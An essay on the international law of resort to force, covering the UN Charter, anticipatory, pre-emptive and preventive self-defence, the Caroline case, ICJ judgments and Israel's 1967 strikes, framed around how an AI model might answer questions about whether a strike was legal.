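# Should AI systems give verdicts on whether a use of force was legal?

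## The question, and the law on going to war

A person who reads about an air raid can ask an AI model, "Was this strike legal?" The question falls under *jus ad bellum*, the international law on when a state may resort to force. A separate body of law governs how attacker and defender alike must fight once a war is under way. A state can therefore go to war lawfully and still commit war crimes, or start an illegal war and bomb only lawful targets.

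Suppose that a country, Norland, bombs a missile base in its neighbour Sudria at midnight and announces that Sudria was going to fire the missiles at dawn. To tell a user whether the strike was legal, a model has to work out whether the law lets a state hit missiles that nobody has fired yet. It also has to work out whether Sudria's government had given the order and what Norland knew. Then it has to apply the rule to the facts. That takes judgement even when nobody disputes the rule or the facts, since someone must still decide whether a launch six hours away is close enough and whether a telephone call might have stopped it. Many people who ask whether the strike was legal also want to know whether Norland was right to carry it out.

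People who agree on one of these parts can disagree on another, as when two lawyers accept the same rule and differ only over the intelligence. Germany's foreign minister declined to judge Israel's June 2025 strikes on Iran because, he said, Germany did not have all the facts, according to *Israel's Iran attack sparks legal debate* (2025), an article by the German broadcaster DW. Selvadurai (2022), in *Law, War and the Penumbra of Uncertainty*, a book on hard cases in this field, distinguishes uncertainty about the law from uncertainty about the facts, and places political, strategic and ethical judgements in a further category of "extra-legal" assessment.

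The last part, whether the act was right, can have a different answer from whether it was legal. Wilmshurst (2005) warns that a state with a legal right to use force may still have reasons of "prudence and principle" to hold back. The warning appears in *Principles of International Law on the Use of Force by States*, a statement of the rules prepared at the London institute Chatham House. Someone may also think it right to invade a country to stop a genocide, yet only a few states accept a legal right to do so without the Security Council's approval.

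### The ban and its two exceptions

The modern rules start from the United Nations Charter of 1945. Article 2(4) forbids members to threaten or use force against any state's "territorial integrity or political independence", or in any other way that conflicts with the UN's purposes.

Lawyers generally accept two exceptions. One is authorisation by the Security Council, the UN body of fifteen states with primary responsibility for peace. Under Article 39, the Council decides whether there is a threat to the peace, a breach of the peace or an act of aggression. If it considers sanctions and other peaceful measures inadequate, Article 42 allows it to take military action. The Council can therefore act against a threat before anyone has attacked.

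The other exception is self-defence. Under Article 51, states keep "the inherent right of individual or collective self-defence if an armed attack occurs", until the Council has taken the measures needed to restore peace. "Collective" means that other states may come to the victim's aid, normally at its request. A state that acts in self-defence must report to the Council immediately. *Modirzadeh briefs UN on self defense and state silence*, from Harvard Law School, mentions a catalogue of more than 400 apparent reports of this kind from 1945 to 2018. A report records a state's claim but doesn't show whether the claim is valid.

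The trigger for self-defence is an armed attack. Wilmshurst includes attacks on a state's embassies and on its forces abroad, but excludes economic pressure, however severe. Other points are less settled. Some judgments suggest that a minor clash does not qualify, while Wilmshurst holds that any use of armed force does. Lawyers have also long disagreed about whether the word "occurs" rules out striking first.

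Some lists of lawful force are longer. *The Virginia-Georgetown Manual Concerning the Use of Force Under International Law* (Graham, 2024), a set of rules drafted by an international group of experts, has five categories: self-defence, Council authorisation, action by regional organisations under a Council decision, the rescue of a state's own nationals abroad, and force on another state's territory with that state's consent. Consent matters a good deal in practice. If a government invites foreign aircraft to bomb insurgents on its soil, the raid does not breach Article 2(4) as long as the pilots stay within the terms of the invitation. A model that assesses self-defence without first checking for consent may miss the deciding issue.

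### Necessity and proportionality

A state that uses force in response to an armed attack must also meet the requirements of necessity and proportionality. Neither word appears in Article 51; the requirements come from customary international law, the unwritten law that forms when states generally follow a practice and accept it as legally required. Graham treats both requirements as beyond dispute.

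Necessity means that nothing short of force would be likely to end or avert the attack. If negotiation or police work offers a realistic chance of stopping it, the state must try that. There must also still be an attack to end or avert. In its 1986 judgment in *Nicaragua v. United States*, the International Court of Justice, the UN's main court, rejected the American claim that measures against Nicaragua were necessary, because they had begun to take effect months after El Salvador's government repulsed the rebel offensive they were supposed to counter. Retaliation for a finished attack fails for the same reason. But a country under occupation can spend months on fruitless talks, or on assembling an army, without losing its right to fight.

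Proportionality limits force by comparing it with the task of stopping the attack, so a defender may need far more force than the attacker used, or far less. In a 2005 case between the Democratic Republic of the Congo and Uganda, Uganda complained of cross-border raids. Its forces had captured towns and airports hundreds of kilometres beyond its frontier, and the Court indicated that this looked out of proportion to the raids. Wilmshurst adds a second limit, that the physical and economic consequences must not be excessive compared with the harm expected from the attack. Graham's version of the rule is based on the task of stopping the attack. If Norland could stop a small raid only by flattening a city, its response would meet the test of need but fail Wilmshurst's additional test.

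### Striking early

Much of the argument over whether strikes are legal is about force used before any attack. These cases fall under three labels, depending on how close the expected attack is.

- *Anticipatory self-defence* is force against an armed attack that is imminent but has not begun. Sudria's crews have fuelled their missiles and Norland intercepts an order to fire at dawn, so Norland bombs the launchers at midnight.
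- *Pre-emptive self-defence* is force against an attack that a state expects but that is not imminent. Norland obtains Sudria's plan to invade next year and bombs the depots where Sudria has begun to store fuel.
- *Preventive self-defence* is force against a capability or danger from which no particular attack is yet expected. Sudria has no known plan against anyone, but it is building a plant that could one day supply material for a nuclear bomb, and Norland destroys the plant.

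Norland doesn't need any of these labels once the missiles are in the air. Graham treats a launch as an armed attack already under way, even though nothing has landed.

The scheme depends on *imminence*, which lawyers measure in more than one way. Some ask how soon the attack will come. Others ask whether the victim will lose its last chance to stop the attack if it waits. Suppose that Sudria will fire its missiles in three weeks but will move them into deep tunnels tomorrow. A raid tonight is pre-emptive under the first test and anticipatory under the second. The choice of test may decide whether the raid is lawful, because both Graham and Wilmshurst reject force against threats that are not imminent.

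Governments and legal writers use "pre-emptive" in different senses. Australia's attorney-general said in 2017 that his country accepts force against an imminent attack but rejects "preemptive" self-defence. France uses "pre-emptive" for a response to an imminent cyberattack, which it allows itself in exceptional circumstances, and rejects "preventive" self-defence. The two governments hold similar positions, though their wording makes them sound opposed. The Lieber Institute's *Assessing the Legality of Israel’s Action Against Iran Under International Law*, a post from a centre at the US military academy at West Point, treats "pre-emptive" and "anticipatory" as synonyms. So the sentence "pre-emptive self-defence is lawful" is of little use to a model unless it is clear which meaning the writer intended.

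### No compulsory judge

In most countries, someone with a legal grievance can take the other side to court without its consent, but a state usually cannot do that to another state. The International Court of Justice says it may not take up a dispute on its own initiative and can hear a case only if the states involved have consented. They can consent by a special agreement about one dispute, by a clause in a treaty, or by a standing declaration that accepts the Court's jurisdiction in disputes with any other state that has made one.

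Most states have made no such declaration. Iceland's declaration in early 2026 brought the number to seventy-five out of 193 UN members (Karsu 2026, *Iceland Recognizes ICJ’s Compulsory Jurisdiction*). States can also limit their declarations with reservations. Canada narrowed its own in 2023 and now requires, among other changes, six months' written notice before another state brings a case. In *Compulsory in Name Only*, Penny (2026) considers the combined result an effective withdrawal.

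Treaty clauses can also give the Court jurisdiction, but only over matters the treaty covers. Donoghue (2021), then the Court's president, said in a speech, *Consent by States to the Jurisdiction of the International Court of Justice*, that about 40 percent of its cases rested mainly on treaties. When Bosnia and Herzegovina sued Serbia over atrocities in the war of 1992–95, the Court's jurisdiction came from the Genocide Convention alone, so the judges had no power to rule on other violations, however grave. A dispute about a strike could therefore reach the Court through a treaty and end without a ruling on whether the strike was lawful.

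The Security Council is not a dependable substitute. Its substantive decisions need nine votes, and any of the five permanent members (China, France, Russia, the United Kingdom and the United States) can veto them. The Charter requires a party to a dispute to abstain when the Council votes on peaceful settlement under Chapter VI, but not when it votes on enforcement under Chapter VII, so a permanent member can veto action against its own war. The law professor Rosa Freedman made this point about the United States and Russia in an interview reported in Birchard's *Iran war* (2026). The Council can still act when no permanent member uses its veto. In March 2026 it condemned Iran's missile and drone strikes on seven Arab states and reaffirmed their right of self-defence, as the Better World Campaign's *UN, Explained* describes.

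Most disputes about force therefore end without a ruling. "They're too political, or too large," the international lawyer Marko Milanovic told DW.

That gives governments and scholars unusual weight. Governments' practice and their statements about what the law requires help form customary law, so a foreign ministry's legal statement is evidence of the rule even when the ministry is arguing in its own interest. But *Quantum of Silence* (Lewis, Modirzadeh and Blum, 2019) found that most conduct and most legal positions in this field draw no public response from other states, and concluded that no amount of silence has clear legal force. A lawyer who counts silent governments as supporters of a strike is therefore making an assumption.

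Scholars have a lesser formal role. The Court applies treaties, custom and general principles of law, and it may consult scholars' writings to help interpret them, according to the Peace Palace Library's *International Court of Justice*. But because there are so few judgments, governments, journalists and AI models all rely on scholars. Graham cautions that positions in this field often reflect views about what the law should be. A count of scholars' opinions is good evidence about a disputed rule, but it doesn't amount to a judgment.

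A use of force can be clearly illegal even if no court has ruled on it. When Iraq invaded Kuwait in 1990, its government claimed an invitation from a "Free Provisional Government of Kuwait". Other states did not accept this claim, and the UN Security Council's resolutions were incompatible with it.

### What a model can answer

Take the midnight raid again, and the user who asks whether it was legal. A model can reply in three main ways.

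- A *verdict* states, in the model's own voice, that the use of force was lawful or unlawful: "Norland's strike was unlawful."
- A *conditional verdict* states what follows if the user accepts a given rule and given facts: "If the law lets a state strike before an imminent attack, and if Norland had a genuine order to fire in its hands and no other way to stop the launch, its raid on the launchers was lawful."
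- A *report of disagreement* sets out who holds which view, why, and how opinion divides, without choosing: "Most international lawyers who have written about the raid call it unlawful because they doubt that an attack was imminent, while a minority accept Norland's claim that it had no later chance to act."

A refusal, such as "I can't discuss the legality of military action", tells the user nothing about the rule, the facts or anyone's opinion of them. A reply that calls the matter "complex and contested" without giving any views or conditions comes close to a refusal, though it sounds more helpful. A report of disagreement withholds only the model's own conclusion. It must say what share of lawyers holds each view, because two views presented side by side look equally supported even if nine lawyers in ten hold one of them.

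Real answers mix these forms. A model might state flatly that preventive force is illegal, which is a claim about the rule, and then make its conclusion about a particular raid depend on what the intelligence showed. The wording can also mislead. A model can write "Most experts consider the strike illegal" to report their opinion without taking a position, but a hurried reader may well think the model has called the strike illegal.

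## May a state strike before it is attacked?

The UN Charter preserves the right of self-defence "if an armed attack occurs". If Norland bombs missiles that Sudria has not fired, Norland's lawyers must explain how those words cover the raid. Among international lawyers, *restrictivists* read the right to use force narrowly and *expansionists* read it broadly, though these are tendencies more than fixed groups. A lawyer who accepts force against an attack expected within hours, but not against one expected next month, looks expansionist to some colleagues and restrictivist to others.

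### The words "if an armed attack occurs"

Restrictivists argue from the article's text that an attack Norland merely expects has not occurred, so Norland does not yet have a right of self-defence. The British scholar Ian Brownlie wrote in 2003 that anticipatory self-defence conflicts with the article's wording, at least at first reading. *What Remains of Law Against War* (O'Connell, 2024) holds that the wording and the negotiating history both require an attack that is under way and a need for force to "halt and repel" it. *Taming the Doctrine of Pre-Emption* (Deeks, 2015), a chapter of the *Oxford Handbook of the Use of Force in International Law*, counts the American scholars Louis Henkin and Philip Jessup among the restrictivists.

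Some expansionists answer that "if" need not mean "only if". Stephen Schwebel, the American judge who dissented in the *Nicaragua* case, refused to read Article 51 as though it said "only if". His reading is grammatically sound, but if the clause does not limit the right of self-defence, it is hard to see why the drafters included it.

Other expansionists accept the limit and ask when an attack begins. The British jurist Humphrey Waldock argued that once there is convincing evidence that an attack is "being actually mounted", it may have begun "though it has not passed the frontier". The Israeli scholar Yoram Dinstein thinks it absurd to make a state absorb a possibly fatal blow "only to prove the immaculate conception of self-defense". *The Existing Scholarly Debate and Judicial Developments in Self-Defence After 1945*, a book chapter that quotes both Brownlie and Waldock, tries to reconcile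 the two schools by defining when an attack legally starts.

Even restrictivists accept some strikes before the first blow lands. Brownlie allowed that a state might intercept a hostile fleet on the high seas if the fleet's government had announced an attack and the ships were nearing the defending state's waters. O'Connell wrote in 2002 that lawyers generally agree a state need not wait for the blow if it is certain that the blow is coming. Wilmshurst warns against overstating the difference between the schools, because many who require an actual attack will treat advanced preparations as one if the other side has the intent and capability to strike. Norland's midnight raid may be lawful on that basis if Sudria's crews have fuelled the missiles and have their orders. The same reasoning does not support a raid to stop an attack planned for next month.

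### The Charter's purpose and the risk of abuse

Restrictivists also appeal to the Charter's purpose. The states that drafted it had just lived through a world war, and they gave the Security Council the job of dealing with threats before they turn into attacks. A government that strikes whenever it foresees an attack takes over that job. Henkin valued the actual-attack rule partly because outsiders can check whether it has been met. An attack, unlike a prediction of one, is plain to see, open to proof and hard to misread or invent. The American political scientist Michael Doyle adds that, unless states agree on what counts as a threat, each may strike first for fear that the other will.

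O'Connell bases her version of the objection on the legal philosopher Lon Fuller's view that a valid rule must be clear enough for people to know beforehand what it forbids. She applies this to the American practice of attacking militants in "poorly governed" places. The government that wants to strike also decides which places fit that description, and she thinks only the UN Security Council may act on such an open-ended standard. The same objection can be made to an elastic definition of imminence.

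Expansionists reply, partly on practical grounds, that a veto may paralyse the Council and that a clear trigger doesn't stop a state determined to lie. Germany, for example, staged a Polish attack on a radio station at Gleiwitz the night before it invaded Poland in 1939. In 1952, Hersch Lauterpacht accepted that when delay would be dangerous, a state must initially decide for itself whether it faces an armed attack, but he denied that it remains the judge of its own case afterwards. Wilmshurst asks for good faith and sound evidence, made public as far as feasible, and for a heavier burden of proof the more irreversible the action.

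These safeguards are weaker in practice than on paper. Governments often strike on intelligence that outsiders cannot see, and few cases reach a court for the later judgment on which Lauterpacht relied. The American law professor Matthew Waxman puts more trust in the imminence requirement. If a state must wait until a specific attack is about to happen, it is more likely to have tried everything else and less likely to have misread its adversary. That is a good argument for allowing force at the last minute and against allowing it any earlier.

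### An "inherent right" older than the Charter

Article 51 refers to an "inherent right", which expansionists take to mean the right as it stood before 1945. Lord Goldsmith, then Britain's attorney-general, made this argument in the House of Lords in April 2004. He said that the drafters did not intend to create a new right and that the Charter left the scope of the existing one unchanged, including the right to act against an imminent attack. An article in the legal journal JUSTICE quotes him to defend Israel's June 2025 strikes on Iran, but the passage covers only imminent attacks, so it does not settle whether those strikes were legal.

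The International Court of Justice partly supported the argument in its 1986 *Nicaragua* judgment. The judges held that Article 51 makes sense only if an inherent right of self-defence exists, and that such a right must be customary, but accepted that the Charter might have "confirmed and influenced" the right's present content. A restrictivist can therefore agree that the right is older than the Charter and still argue that states narrowed it in 1945.

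The expansionist needs to show that the old custom allowed force against an attack that had not begun, and that this part of the custom survived. As evidence of the old custom, lawyers usually cite the burning of the steamboat Caroline in 1837.

### The *Caroline*

In December 1837, rebels against British rule in Upper Canada and American volunteers held Navy Island in the Niagara River. The American steamer *Caroline* ferried supplies to them from the New York shore. On the night of 29 December, a British force crossed the river, boarded the steamer while it was moored on the American side, set it on fire and sent it drifting towards Niagara Falls. At least one American died in the raid.

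Britain claimed self-defence. The dispute revived when New York arrested a man from Upper Canada, Alexander McLeod, for murder in connection with the raid. In April 1841 the US secretary of state, Daniel Webster, wrote to the British minister in Washington that Britain would have to show a necessity of self-defence that was "instant, overwhelming, leaving no choice of means, and no moment for deliberation", and that the raiders had done nothing unreasonable or excessive. Webster sent this standard again in 1842 to Lord Ashburton, a special British envoy. Ashburton accepted it, argued that the raid had met it, and regretted that Britain had not apologised at once. Webster let the matter drop, although the two governments had never agreed on whether the raid met the standard.

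The formula gained authority a century later, when the tribunals at Nuremberg and Tokyo cited it in judging German and Japanese leaders. Deeks reports that supporters of anticipatory self-defence treat the citations as proof that the right existed before the Charter. They may well be right, but the tribunals' cases concerned wars that began before the Charter, so they did not need to decide what Article 51 had changed.

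The incident itself raises other doubts. The rebellion was already under way, and Wilmshurst cites the *Caroline* as a case of a state that had suffered one attack and acted in anticipation of another. That makes it a poor precedent for a state that has not yet been attacked. The danger also came from an armed band, not the United States. And the letters limited raids between countries at peace, but in 1837 there was no general ban on war, and either government could have declared war without breaking any treaty like the Charter.

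Some expansionists have the opposite objection, that the formula is too strict. Doyle finds that almost no use of force in history satisfies it. Taken literally, "no moment for deliberation" would rule out most air raids, since someone has to choose the targets and brief the pilots. Lawyers who invoke the *Caroline* today usually mean a looser rule, that the attack must be imminent and force must be the only way to stop it.

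### Weapons that give little warning

In 1837 an invader had to gather men and boats, and the other side could usually see this happening. Now a nuclear missile may arrive within minutes, a terrorist cell hides its preparations, and a cyberattack can reach its target in under a second. Christopher Greenwood, a British scholar who later sat on the International Court, argues that an attack with weapons of mass destruction can count as imminent earlier than a conventional attack would, because a government cannot protect its people once such an attack has started. The United States went further in its 2002 National Security Strategy, claiming a right to act first even if it was unsure when and where the enemy would attack. The American scholar Michael Schmitt warns that states in danger will ignore a rule that fits only older kinds of war.

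However, terrible weapons also make mistakes more harmful. Deeks points out that a threatened state will usually be unsure whether its adversary has a usable weapon or intends to use it. Some new technology may also make it safer to wait, such as a drone or satellite that can watch a site for weeks.

In *The Law of Self-Defence and the New Argumentative Landscape*, Van Steenberghe (2016) raises the more basic objection that fellow expansionists increasingly argue from policy and pay less attention to what states do. Only states can change the law, through their practice, so a good reason for changing it is not enough.

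States have given lawyers little evidence of when they consider a first strike lawful. In September 2007 Israel bombed a nearly complete reactor at al Kibar in Syria, which the CIA later described as a plant for making plutonium, probably built with North Korean help. Syria was some way from producing material for a bomb, so the threat was far from imminent enough to meet Webster's formula. Almost no government criticised the raid. Deeks wonders whether states have become more tolerant of force against such programmes, but she declines to infer a new rule from one case. Syria had few friends and had built the reactor in secret, which may explain much of the silence, and silence has no clear legal force anyway. She also observes that states seldom invoke anticipatory or pre-emptive self-defence as their legal justification, even when they defend the doctrine in speeches.

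### What the International Court left open

Two of the Court's judgments come up constantly in this debate, and lawyers on either side can find a helpful sentence in them.

In *Nicaragua*, the United States argued that it was defending El Salvador against an attack that had already happened. Neither party raised the question of an imminent attack, and the International Court of Justice said it "expresses no view on that issue". In the next paragraph, the judges wrote that a state exercising individual self-defence must have been "the victim of an armed attack". Restrictivists can quote that sentence, but the judges had just set the question aside and are unlikely to have meant to answer it a few lines later.

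In *Armed Activities on the Territory of the Congo*, a case between Congo and Uganda, the International Court of Justice (2005) again expressed no view on imminent threats, because Uganda insisted that it had been responding to past attacks and not to an anticipated one. The Court did examine a document in which the Ugandan High Command had set out its reasons for keeping troops in Congo, and found the security needs listed there "essentially preventative". Only one of the five objectives concerned past events. The others included denying Sudan the use of Congolese territory and making sure that a political vacuum did not harm Uganda.

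Uganda had real grievances, including a June 1998 rebel attack on a technical school at Kichwamba in which 33 students died and 106 were abducted. But the judges found no satisfactory proof that Congo's government had been involved in the raids, and they rejected the claim of self-defence against Congo. They added that Article 51 does not let a state use force to protect "perceived security interests" beyond the article's strict confines, and that a worried state has other means, above all the Security Council.

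After 2005 a government would have great difficulty defending preventive force before the Court. The Court has not decided whether a state may use force against an imminent attack, so an AI model that tells a user the Court has banned or approved anticipatory self-defence is factually wrong.

### Attempts at a common statement

The American strategy of 2002 and the invasion of Iraq in 2003 led several bodies to try to write the rule down. In 2004, the UN's High-level Panel on Threats, Challenges and Change, appointed by Secretary-General Kofi Annan, concluded that a threatened state may act if the attack is imminent, no other means would deflect it and the response is proportionate. The panel said that a state that fears a more distant threat should take its evidence to the Security Council.

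Annan agreed in his 2005 report, *In Larger Freedom*, writing that "imminent threats are fully covered by Article 51" and that lawyers had long recognised this. At the World Summit that September, the General Assembly declared the Charter sufficient to deal with the full range of threats but did not say what Article 51 means.

Many governments did not share Annan's reading. The Non-Aligned Movement, a bloc of more than a hundred mostly developing countries, had replied to the panel that Article 51 is restrictive and should not be rewritten or reinterpreted. Because the bloc contains a majority of UN members, its objection makes it hard to claim that states agree on anticipatory self-defence. The objection's weight is uncertain, though, because a joint declaration may not match what individual members claim when they feel threatened. Pakistan, which later joined the bloc, defended its military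 action in Kashmir before the Security Council in 1950 as a precaution against a possible Indian invasion, according to the article in JUSTICE.

The Chatham House principles, also of 2005, are more detailed but come from a much narrower group. The institute sent seven questions to a small group of lawyers and international relations scholars in Britain, then held a meeting to discuss a paper based on their answers. Its staff wrote the principles afterwards. Wilmshurst lists thirteen participants, including Sir Michael Wood, then the Foreign Office's legal adviser, and cautions that the text does not necessarily represent the views of them all. The principles are a careful statement by well-placed British experts, but they don't show what international lawyers worldwide think.

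The principles allow force against an imminent attack, a position that Wilmshurst describes as "widely, though not universally, accepted". They reject preventive force partly because, if Norland destroys a threat that has not yet taken shape, nobody can establish afterwards whether an attack would have come.

One of the thirteen, Daniel Bethlehem, later became the Foreign Office's legal adviser and in 2012 published his own principles on self-defence against armed groups such as al-Qaeda. He would judge imminence by how immediate and probable the attack is, whether it belongs to a continuing pattern, how much harm it would do, and whether the defender is likely to get another chance to stop it with less harm to bystanders. He would not require the defender to know exactly where the attack will come or what form it will take. He would also let a state strike an armed group in another country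 if that country is unable or unwilling to deal with the group.

Wilmshurst and Wood published a critical response the following year. O'Connell describes the proposals as part of a series of attempts to loosen Article 51, and notes that the Obama administration's lawyers relied on them in their memos on targeted killing. The article in JUSTICE welcomes the same development and credits Bethlehem with giving it momentum. Bethlehem wrote the 2012 list about armed groups, so anyone who uses it to defend an attack on a state should explain why it applies.

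### Which views are now in the minority

Deeks cautiously estimated in January 2015 that the views at both ends of the debate had become minority positions: that a state must suffer an armed attack before it may respond, and that preventive self-defence is lawful. Her estimate was a scholar's reading of the field, not a survey. Van Steenberghe claimed more boldly a year later that orthodoxy had "dramatically switched" from restrictivist to expansionist, but he writes as an expansionist, so his claim calls for some caution. Both assessments are now more than ten years old, and the restrictivist position still has active defenders, including O'Connell.

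The positions between the two ends are easy to misreport. Deeks writes that many states and scholars are comfortable with anticipatory self-defence, by which she means force against an attack that is close in time and virtually certain. She places the idea that a state may act on its last chance to prevent an attack under pre-emptive self-defence, which only "some" defend. Wilmshurst treats the last chance as part of imminence itself. So a model can fairly report that the actual-attack rule has become a minority view, but not that most lawyers would approve a strike weeks before the expected attack just because the chance to prevent it would soon be gone.

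### Near in time, or the last chance to act

Measuring imminence by nearness in time is attractive because an attack an hour away leaves little time for diplomacy and little doubt about the other side's intentions. But a state's only chance to save itself may come much earlier.

The last-chance test deals with that weakness. On Schmitt's version, a state may use force in its last window for an effective defence only if the enemy has both the intent and the capacity to attack. Wilmshurst would also consider how grave the attack would be, whether it would come without warning, where the victim is located and whether the same enemy has attacked before. But the window depends on the defender as well as the attacker. A country with good air defences can wait longer than a weak one, so the same threat may entitle one neighbour to strike months before another. The window can also close when no attack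 was ever coming. Without firm proof of intent, the test would therefore let a state bomb any rival whose defences were about to improve.

Whether a strike is judged legal can depend on which test is applied, as a hypothetical case shows. On 1 March, Norland obtains an order in which Sudria's president directs six submarines to bombard Norland's ports on 20 March. The submarines will sail that night, and Norland cannot find them once they are at sea, so it bombs them at their berths. Assume that the order is genuine, that talks have failed and that Norland uses no more force than it needs.

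If only an actual attack counts, the raid is unlawful. A follower of Waldock might say that Sudria is already mounting its attack, but that is hard to argue when its vessels are still in harbour nineteen days beforehand. The raid also fails the test of nearness in time, because Norland could use those days to go to the Security Council, warn Sudria publicly and call on its allies. It passes the last-chance test. It would also pass a preventive test, even without the president's order, if the submarines posed a grave enough danger.

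Moving the raid earlier or later changes the answers:

| When Norland bombs the submarines | Actual attack only | Imminent in time | Last chance | Preventive |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Sudria is still building them and has no known plan to attack | Unlawful | Unlawful | Unlawful | Lawful |
| Sudria has ordered the attack, but the submarines will stay in port for another week | Unlawful | Unlawful | Unlawful | Lawful |
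| Sudria has ordered the attack, and the submarines sail tonight | Unlawful | Unlawful | Lawful | Lawful |
| The submarines are in position and will fire within the hour | Depends on when an attack begins | Lawful | Lawful | Lawful |
| The submarines have started firing | Lawful | Lawful | Lawful | Lawful |

Even under the last-chance test, a lawyer needs to know a lot about submarines before approving the raid on the night they sail. If an ally's navy could track them, Norland would have another chance to strike the next week, so the raid would be unlawful under that test too.

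## Israel's first strikes of 1967 and 1981

Israel struck first against Egypt in June 1967 and against an Iraqi nuclear reactor in June 1981. The Security Council unanimously condemned the 1981 raid but never condemned the 1967 attack. Deeks reports that a number of scholars regard the 1967 attack as a classic example of anticipatory self-defence.

### How the 1967 war began

From 1957 a UN force was stationed on the Egyptian side of the border with Israel. In mid-May 1967 Soviet officials told Egypt that Israel was about to attack Syria. Egypt's president, Gamal Abdel Nasser, ordered the UN force out and sent tens of thousands of troops into the Sinai desert. He also closed the Straits of Tiran, the sea route to Israel's southern port of Eilat, to Israeli ships and to strategic cargoes such as oil. Israel mobilised its army. Cairo radio broadcast threats to destroy Israel, and at the end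 of the month Jordan joined Egypt and Syria in a defence pact.

On 5 June 1967, Israeli aircraft attacked air bases in Egypt, Syria and Jordan. They destroyed about 80 percent of those countries' warplanes on the ground, according to *The Notion of a "Pre-emptive War"* (Kurtulus, 2007). Israeli troops then occupied Sinai, the Gaza Strip, the West Bank and the Golan Heights.

Israel gave the Security Council a different account. At 3:10 that morning in New York, its ambassador told the Council's president that Egyptian land and air forces had moved against Israel. Twenty minutes later the Egyptian ambassador reported an Israeli attack. Both governments invoked Article 51. The UN Security Council's *Provisional agenda* (1967) records the UN secretary-general, U Thant, saying that his sources had "no means of ascertaining how the hostilities were initiated". The UN force had already left the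 border, and much of its information came from Egyptian liaison officers.

The next day, Israel's foreign minister, Abba Eban, repeated that Egyptian forces had engaged first. His speech, in the UN Security Council's *Security Council Official Records* (1967), also quoted Nasser as promising "total war" to destroy Israel. In his own speech, Nasser had made that threat conditional on an Israeli attack on Egypt or Syria.

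American officials soon stopped believing the Israeli account. In a 1968 memorandum collected in the Jewish Virtual Library's *Lyndon Johnson Administration*, Harold Saunders, who worked on the White House's national security staff, recalled that it "soon became very clear" that Israel had launched a pre-emptive strike. Israel's cabinet had recorded a reason close to anticipatory self-defence. In a decision that Kurtulus quotes, ministers found that Arab armies were preparing an attack on several fronts that threatened Israel's existence, and ordered a strike to prevent it. Israel did not make that legal claim to the Council, so the war is a weak precedent for anticipatory self-defence.

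### The blockade as the first blow

Eban also later argued to the General Assembly that the closure of the straits was itself an act of war, which made the question of who fired first "momentously irrelevant". If that is right, Israel was responding to an attack and did not need to rely on anticipatory self-defence.

The State Department's legal adviser doubted this in a 1967 memorandum. He wrote that closing the straits, or even mining them, was not in itself an armed attack, and that an actual attack on Israeli shipping would not have justified an all-out assault on Egypt. *Looking Back at the June 1967 Middle East War* (2017), an article in the American socialist magazine New Politics, cites the memorandum and reports that no Israeli-flagged ship had used the straits for almost two years. But Israel imported oil through the straits on foreign ships, and Eban told the Council that the port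 handled nearly all of Israel's vital fuel.

The blockade argument became somewhat stronger in 1974, when the General Assembly included the blockade of another state's ports in its definition of aggression. But an act of aggression is not necessarily an armed attack that triggers the right of self-defence, and a definition adopted in 1974 is weak evidence of the law in 1967.

### No condemnation and no endorsement

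On 6 June the Security Council called for a ceasefire without blaming anyone. The Soviet Union then proposed a resolution condemning Israel's "aggressive activities" as a gross violation of the Charter (UN Security Council, *Union of Soviet Socialist Republics*, 1967). Four members voted for the condemnation, eleven abstained and none voted against.

The Soviet Union tried again in the General Assembly. The preamble of its draft lost on 4 July by 57 votes to 36, with 24 abstentions, according to the Jewish Virtual Library's *Six-Day War* (1967). A Yugoslav draft that called for Israel's withdrawal won a majority, 53 to 46 by the same account, but not the two-thirds it needed.

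Stephen Schwebel, who later became a judge of the International Court, wrote in 1970 that the defeat of efforts at the UN to condemn Israel suggested it had acted defensively. JUSTICE quotes him in support of the 2025 strikes on Iran. But the Belgian scholar Tom Ruys found that Canada, Denmark, Norway and several others saw no use in assigning blame and wanted to concentrate on peace, and that no UN member explicitly endorsed Israel's action as legal. The Arab states and nineteen others condemned it outright, so Deeks's remark that Israel met with little criticism at the UN is hard to accept.

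Ruys's findings appear in Opinio Juris' *Does the Six Day War Support "Elongated" Imminence?* (2013), a blog post that led to an argument between two lawyers, Kevin Jon Heller and Michael Lewis. Lewis replied that the states that condemned the strike were almost all Soviet satellites or African governments that followed Moscow, and that India was angry because an Israeli aircraft had killed three of its peacekeepers. Heller answered that India and Spain did not belong to the Soviet bloc. He also put the burden of proof on Lewis, who wanted to use the war as evidence for a looser test of imminence and so needed to show that states had accepted such a test. Heller's argument is stronger, because although Lewis gives good reasons to discount some of the criticism, he does not name a government that endorsed the strike as lawful.

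A model can therefore report that the UN's main bodies did not condemn Israel's attack, but it would be wrong to add that they found the attack lawful.

### Was Egypt about to attack?

On 26 May 1967, Secretary of State Dean Rusk told President Johnson that Israel was reporting an imminent Egyptian and Syrian attack. "Our intelligence does not confirm this Israeli estimate," Rusk (1967) wrote in *Memorandum From Secretary of State Rusk to President Johnson*. The public could not read such documents until much later.

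Kurtulus uses declassified documents and earlier research to argue that the crisis had eased by the end of May. Egypt had moved few more troops into Sinai, and the CIA judged the forces there to be "defensive in character". Egypt's strongest armoured division was in defensive positions behind the Mitla and Gidi passes. Nasser's vice-president was due in Washington for talks on 7 June.

Kurtulus concludes that the 1967 war was not pre-emptive, but he tests it against conditions taken from Cold War thinking about nuclear weapons. One is that each side must have offensive weapons that the other could destroy, and he finds that Israel's aircraft were not vulnerable in this way. A lawyer has no reason to adopt that condition. Kurtulus's evidence about the Egyptian army's positions is more useful than his definition of pre-emption.

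The Israeli historian Michael Oren argues that Egypt planned to strike first, on 27 May, in an operation called Dawn, and that Nasser cancelled it after a Soviet warning. The historian Roland Popp disputes this, and Kurtulus finds his criticism convincing. Even if Oren is right, Nasser had cancelled the plan nine days before Israel attacked.

It is harder to establish what Israel's leaders believed. New Politics quotes Menachem Begin, who joined the cabinet just before the war, as saying in 1982 that the Egyptian concentrations "do not prove that Nasser was really about to attack us". It also cites the memoirs of Yitzhak Rabin, then chief of staff, who recalled that on 1 June the defence minister, Moshe Dayan, wanted to attack before Egypt had fully fortified its positions. The article concludes that Israel committed clear aggression and treats Israel's warnings of an Egyptian attack as a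 pretext.

Other evidence suggests that the fear was real, at least for part of the government. The American ambassador reported that Israel's government "cannot be convinced Nasser will not strike first", and that officials thought the country would probably be lost if he did (Barbour, in *Telegram From the Embassy in Israel to the Department of State*). Two days before the war, the CIA's *The Current Focus of the Near East Crisis* (1967) described a growing belief in Israel that it must soon either strike or get firm Western guarantees to avoid an eventually fatal defeat. This was a fear of losing the last good chance to fight, and it doesn't show that Egypt was about to attack.

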